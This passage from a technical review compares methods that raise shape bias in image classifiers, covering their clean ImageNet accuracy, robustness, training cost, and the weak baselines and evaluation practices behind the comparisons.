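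### Corruption errors of stylized transformers

Naseer and colleagues report that stylized training makes transformers much less robust. The table gives their mCE on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

| Network | Ordinary images | Stylized images only |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 71.1 | 94.4 |
| DeiT-S | 54.6 | 84.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 77.3 |

Naseer and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training for more shape bias makes networks more vulnerable. But only the ordinary DeiTs were trained with augmentation, which can change corruption error considerably. The paper lists a corruption error of 65.3 for a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, 11.4 points lower than for the ordinary ResNet-50. The two ResNet-50s in the table were both trained without such augmentation, and their errors differ by only 0.6 points.

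The stylized transformers were also much worse on clean photographs. The stylized DeiT-T misclassified 59.5% of them even without added noise or blur, so its corruption error was bound to be high. The increases of 23 and 29 points are therefore weak evidence about the effect of shape bias. The same problem affects the finding that stylized DeiTs were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

### Does the score predict performance across many networks?

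*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* tests whether the shape-bias score predicts performance in general. It compares 48 ResNet-50s on ordinary photographs, corrupted or difficult images, unfamiliar styles such as sketches, and adversarial attacks. Because the models share one architecture, the comparison avoids a problem with earlier ones, in which a better architecture could improve both shape bias and robustness.

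Apart from the steady fall in clean accuracy as the score rose, the results depended on the kind of training:

- Among networks without adversarial training, a higher score went with somewhat better accuracy on unfamiliar styles, but had no clear relation to accuracy on corrupted images or under attack.
- Among adversarially trained networks, performance first rose with the score and then fell. The best results on unfamiliar styles and under attack came at scores near 50%.

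A high shape-bias score can be misleading. The network trained on the largest adversarial changes scored 74%, and its accuracy under a weak attack was 53.6%, compared with 18.4% for the ordinary ResNet-50. But it was less robust than the ordinary network to almost everything else, with lower accuracy on ImageNet-C (30.7% against 41.1%) and on sketches (17.2% against 24.1%).

The study also tested whether shape-biased networks are better at using coarse detail. Several of the losses and side classifiers described earlier are based on the assumption that they are. The study measured how much accuracy networks kept when fine detail was removed from photographs. Networks with higher shape-bias scores tended to keep more, but the network trained only on stylized images kept 56%, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. Training a network to prefer shape therefore doesn't necessarily teach it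 to classify images without fine detail.

These are correlations, and the adversarially trained networks had nearly identical training settings, so the pattern among them may not hold more widely. The study also relies on the cue-conflict score, so we can't tell from the results whether better shape recognition would help. They do show that the score can't replace direct tests of robustness.

### Methods that improve both

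Some methods raise both shape bias and robustness, as the mixture of stylized and ordinary images and Li and colleagues' split label did for ResNet-50. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) first trains a network to represent object silhouettes, then continues with contrastive learning. It reports a higher shape-bias score and better performance on unfamiliar kinds of image.

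The two style-transfer methods fit Mummadi and colleagues' explanation because both add variety to the training images. That explanation is harder to apply to Mao and colleagues' discrete tokens, which improved both measures without changing the style of the training photographs.

Even there, robustness did not always increase with the use of shape. The transformer that received only tokens did best on stylized images and sketches, but it had a higher corruption error than the original transformer.

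## Do these methods keep clean accuracy better than style-transfer training?

Most of these methods keep clean accuracy far better than training on stylized images alone. There is little evidence that they keep it better than style-transfer training that ends with fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, because that procedure does not reduce clean accuracy.

The table compares each network with the ordinary network from the same experiment, except that the DeiT baselines come from Touvron and colleagues. The last column gives the shape-bias score unless it names another measure. The scores for the three stylized ResNet-50s and the split label come from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*

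| Method | Network | Test photographs | Ordinary | With method | Difference, in points | Shape measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized images only | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 60.2% | −15.9 | 21% → 81% |
| Stylized and ordinary | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.6% | −1.5 | 21% → 35% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ordinary | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7% | +0.6 | 21% → 20% |
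| Stylized images only | DeiT-S | ImageNet | 79.8% | 52.5% | −27.3 | Unreported → 93% |
| Split label | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.4% | 76.9% | +0.5 | 21% → 26% |
| InfoDrop | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 73.8% | 73.3% | −0.5 | Cue-conflict images named by shape, 22.2% → 22.8% |
| PAR | AlexNet | ImageNet | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Sketch accuracy, 12.0% → 13.1% |
| Prototypes with side classifier | ResNet-50 | Ten ImageNet classes | 99.1% | 98.2% | −0.9 | 26% → 50% |
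| ReBias | ResNet-18 | Nine ImageNet classes | 90.8% | 91.9% | +1.1 | Unreported |
| Rotated patches as negatives | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 77.6% | 78.2% | +0.6 | 28% → 34% |
| Larger kernels | RepLKNet | ImageNet | 82.1% | 83.1% | +1.0 | Higher, shown only in a plot |
| Permuted AdaIN | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.1% | 77.7% | +0.6 | About the same |
| Dilated max-pooling | ResNeXt-50 | Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | −12.8 | Unreported |
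| SagNet | ResNet-18 | 16 ImageNet categories | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Higher, shown only in a plot |
| Strongest activations only | ResNet-18 | Ten ImageNet classes, first set | 87.8% | 89.4% | +1.6 | Stylized accuracy, 49.3% → 55.4% |
| Discrete tokens | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 78.7% | 79.5% | +0.8 | 42% → 62% |
| Shape distillation, class token | DeiT-T | ImageNet | 72.2% | 71.8% | −0.4 | Unreported → 35% |
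| Shape distillation, class token | DeiT-S | ImageNet | 79.8% | 75.3% | −4.5 | Unreported → 39% |
| Event-camera teacher | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 73.9% | 69.7% | −4.2 | 21% → 38% |
| Photograph and edge networks | ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 62.2% | 65.7% | +3.5 | Unreported |

Excluding the stylized networks, nine rows give accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In seven, accuracy is within a point of the ordinary network's, and both large drops come from distillation. But most of the methods that kept their accuracy changed the shape measure by only a few points. Discrete tokens are the clear exception, raising it by 20 points with no loss of accuracy.

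### The comparator decides the answer

Whether these methods keep clean accuracy better depends on which style-transfer network they are compared with. A method could lose 15 points of ImageNet accuracy and still beat the network trained only on stylized images, and nearly every method in the table beats it. Mixing ordinary photographs into the training set recovers about 90% of that network's loss, and the two distilled networks with large losses are less accurate than the mixed network. To beat the fine-tuned network, a method has to gain more than half a point over ordinary training, and permuted AdaIN and the split label only match it.

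Papers that propose alternatives to style-transfer training often cite its weakest version as their motivation. Naseer and colleagues introduced the shape token because training directly on stylized images had greatly reduced their transformers' accuracy. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues likewise object that stylized training can lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Both objections are correct for training on stylized images alone, but neither group tests its method against the recipe that includes the final round.

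### What fine-tuning does to the shape bias

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* measured the released weights of all three stylized networks. The next table shows its results for these and several other networks, all ResNet-50s tested on the same system with the same image preparation. The stylized test uses only 16 broad categories, so its accuracies are much higher than those in tests with all 1,000 classes.

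| Training | ImageNet | Shape-bias score | Stylized images | Sketches | Renditions | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 21% | 37.1% | 24.1% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Stylized only | 60.2% | 81% | 90.9% | 30.1% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Stylized and ordinary | 74.6% | 35% | 91.0% | 29.7% | 41.6% | 46.9% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 76.7% | 20% | 45.0% | 26.9% | 38.9% | 43.6% |
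| Shape label only | 76.2% | 28% | 64.5% | 27.9% | 40.6% | 47.6% |
| Split label | 76.9% | 26% | 56.0% | 28.4% | 40.8% | 48.3% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 52% | 57.5% | 32.6% | 46.8% | 59.5% |
| 600 epochs with Mixup, CutMix and other changes | 80.1% | 21% | 36.9% | 29.2% | 40.6% | 50.9% |

Training on stylized images alone raises the shape-bias score by 60 points, and training on the mixture raises it by 14, but after fine-tuning the score is back at the level of ordinary training. None of the three stylized networks therefore combines a high shape-bias score with full accuracy.

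The measurements in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* agree, even when the networks can predict any of the 1,000 classes. In that setting, the ordinary network scores 18%, the mixed one 37% and the fine-tuned one 20%.

The fine-tuned network still recognises shape better than the ordinary one. It keeps about half of the mixed network's improvement on sketches and renditions, about 40% of its improvement on corrupted images, and about 70% of its improvement in shape sensitivity. The fine-tuned network's 95% confidence interval for shape sensitivity lies well above the ordinary network's. The final round of training seems to restore the preference for texture without erasing what the network has learned about shape.

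The mixed network recognises stylized images as well as the stylized-only network does, yet on cue-conflict images it gives the texture answer about two times out of three. One possible reason is that it uses texture when the texture indicates a class, as in cue-conflict images, and shape when it doesn't, as in stylized images, whose textures come from paintings. The mixed network was also trained on AdaIN images like those in the stylized test, which would raise its accuracy there.

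### Split labels on equal terms

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* includes the networks that Li and colleagues released, which allows a direct comparison with the fine-tuned stylized network. Clean accuracy is practically equal, with the split-label network ahead by less than 0.2 points. But it leads by 11 points on stylized images, almost 5 on corrupted images, and between 1 and 2 on sketches and renditions. Its shape-bias score is six points higher.

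The split label scores lower on one test, a relabelled version of the ImageNet validation photographs, with 86.2% against 88.3%. The test seems to have used only 326 photographs, because every accuracy the study gives for it corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 326. If so, the two-point gap would be seven photographs.

The split-label network therefore looks better than the fine-tuned stylized network for keeping clean accuracy while improving on unusual images. However, this advantage may not come from the second label. The network with shape labels alone does almost as well as the split-label network on sketches, renditions and corrupted images, and better on stylized ones. Its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower than the split-label network's and level with that of ordinary training.

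The collection also includes a second ResNet-50 with ordinary training, from a different research group. It has the same shape-bias score of 21%, but its accuracy is 75.8%, 0.3 points below the first. A lead of 0.2 points is smaller than that gap and too small to be meaningful. Even the split label's lead of 0.7 points over ordinary training is only about twice the gap.

Shape-bias scores also vary between studies, even for identical weights. The two studies that scored the stylized networks differ by about two points for the mixed network and three for the fine-tuned one. Differences in image preparation could be one cause. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* warns that some published results come from inconsistent preparation, and that even the way software decodes JPEG files can change a result. A difference of two or three points between papers is therefore weak evidence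 that a method affected shape bias.

Separate shape and texture measurements would be useful for the split-label network as well. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* lists one network from Li and colleagues under the name "Shape Bias Augmentation", which the earlier study uses for the network with shape labels alone. The sensitivities of 0.68 for shape and 0.55 for texture therefore probably describe that network, not the split-label one. The best evidence that the split label teaches both cues is still Li and colleagues' own tests on sketches and materials.

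### Two networks without a shape-bias method

The last two rows of the table come from training methods that were not designed around shape and texture labels. DeepAugment distorts training photographs by passing them through image-processing networks with randomly altered weights, and AugMix blends several altered copies of a photograph. Used together, they raised the shape-bias score to 52% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

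That result is unusual for this collection, where accuracy generally falls as the score rises. Three other networks, trained on adversarial or noisy images, scored between 48% and 54% but reached only 67% to 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is at least five points more accurate than any of them, so a network can score above 50% without losing much accuracy.

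The 600-epoch network is 3.2 points more accurate than the split-label network and slightly better on sketches, although its shape-bias score is no higher than the ordinary network's. It also does no better than the ordinary network on stylized images, so the longer recipe doesn't fully replace style-mixed training. But the half-point gains in the first table are small compared with what a better training recipe can achieve.

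### Several methods under one recipe

Released networks differ in training length and many other settings. Retraining the methods under one recipe removes most of this variation, and Kalischek and colleagues did so with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Experiments by Kihara and colleagues (2026, on event cameras) and by Bahng and colleagues (on ReBias) also included stylized training. Each difference below is relative to the ordinary network in the same experiment.

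| Network and data | Version of stylized training | Its difference, in points | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Stylized only | −17.9 | Split label +0.6, InfoDrop −0.5 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Stylized and ordinary | −1.7 | Event-camera teacher −4.2, edge-map teacher −2.7 |
| ResNet-18, nine classes | Stylized and ordinary | −2.4 | ReBias +1.1 |

The alternatives keep much more clean accuracy than training on stylized images alone. They did better than training on a mixture of stylized and ordinary images in one experiment and worse in another. ReBias did better on nine broad classes, where its accuracy had a standard error of 1.7 points. The mixture did better on full ImageNet, where it also produced more shape bias than either teacher did. None of these experiments tested the strongest version of stylized training, which adds a final round on ordinary photographs.

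Kalischek and colleagues also include permuted AdaIN and SagNets in their collection, and they conclude that none of the methods they tested beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin on the texture-bias test sets.

### What the methods cost

A method that keeps accuracy may still require a lot of computation. The table covers the computation needed for training, and notes where a method also adds computation when the trained model is used.

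| Method | Extra training | Extra network | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized only | 60 epochs after ordinary training | None | Once per photograph |
| Stylized and ordinary, then fine-tuned | Equivalent of 150 epochs after ordinary training | None | Once per photograph |
| Split label | Twice as many images per epoch | AdaIN network, during training | New image each time |
| InfoDrop | Final round on clean images | None | None |
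| PAR | Five epochs on ImageNet, after ordinary training | Small side classifier | None |
| Prototypes with side classifier | Up to 40 epochs after ordinary training | Small side classifier | None |
| ReBias | Two networks train together | BagNet-18 | None |
| Permuted AdaIN | None | None | Only swaps statistics inside the network |
| Discrete tokens | Encoder and codebook train beforehand | Encoder, also needed after training | None |
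| Shape distillation | Teacher processes the training images | ResNet-50 | Once, for the teacher's images |

Geirhos and colleagues trained for 45 epochs on the doubled dataset, equivalent to 90 ordinary epochs, and then for a final 60, which makes 150 in total. The recipe that loses no accuracy therefore needs much more training than the one that loses 16 points.

The split label needs far more style transfer than Stylized-ImageNet does, because Li and colleagues make new images in every epoch. At Huang and Belongie's speed of about six and a half hours for all of ImageNet, style transfer for a 100-epoch run would take about 27 days on a single graphics card. Newer hardware or several cards would shorten this, but the amount of computation still grows with the number of epochs. Storing one restyled copy of each photograph would take less computation but would give the network less variety.

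Li and colleagues also tried a simpler way to use both cues, combining the predictions of their shape-label and texture-label networks. The pair reached 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the 76.9% of the single network with split labels. But the pair takes twice as much computation per prediction and was less robust. Its accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack was 20.4%, compared with 27.4% for the single network, and it was slightly worse on corrupted and stylized images.

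Permuted AdaIN takes the least compute of the methods in the table. InfoDrop also needs no second network, but Shi and colleagues set its temperature separately for each task, and the table doesn't include the training runs needed to search for these values.

### Why the methods can't be ranked

The baselines differ too much to compare accuracy across these experiments. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 73.8% on ImageNet in one experiment and 77.1% in another. This 3.3-point gap is larger than any gain on full ImageNet in the first table. A weak baseline also leaves more room for improvement, so a method that raises its accuracy by half a point may add nothing to a stronger one.

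Several results come from tasks much easier than ImageNet, with only nine or ten classes or, in PAR's case, the tiny images of CIFAR-10. These experiments can show that a method works in principle, but they give little evidence of how much clean accuracy it would keep on ImageNet, which includes 120 breeds of dog.

Some comparisons also change more than one thing. The split-label networks differ from those trained on Stylized-ImageNet in batch normalisation and strength of restyling as well as in labels, so part of the new labels' apparent advantage may come from these other differences.

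Tuning and stopping rules also give some methods an advantage that an ordinary network doesn't get. Li and colleagues chose the weight of the shape label on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the same kind of photographs they later used for testing. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues stopped training according to validation accuracy minus texture accuracy, so they directly selected for lower texture accuracy.

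Kalischek and colleagues found that many papers don't report how the final version of a network was chosen. They compared three rules: taking the epoch with the best test result, averaging the last few epochs, and taking the epoch that did best on ordinary validation photographs. They advise against the first because it uses the test images to choose the epoch, and they warn that changing the rule can reverse the ranking of two methods.

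Finally, many of the accuracies come from a single run. Geirhos and colleagues and Li and colleagues report one accuracy for each ImageNet network, with no measure of variation. The prototype network's 98.2% is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but its 99.1% baseline is a single run. Differences of half a point are common in the first table, and most of them depend on at least one single-run result.
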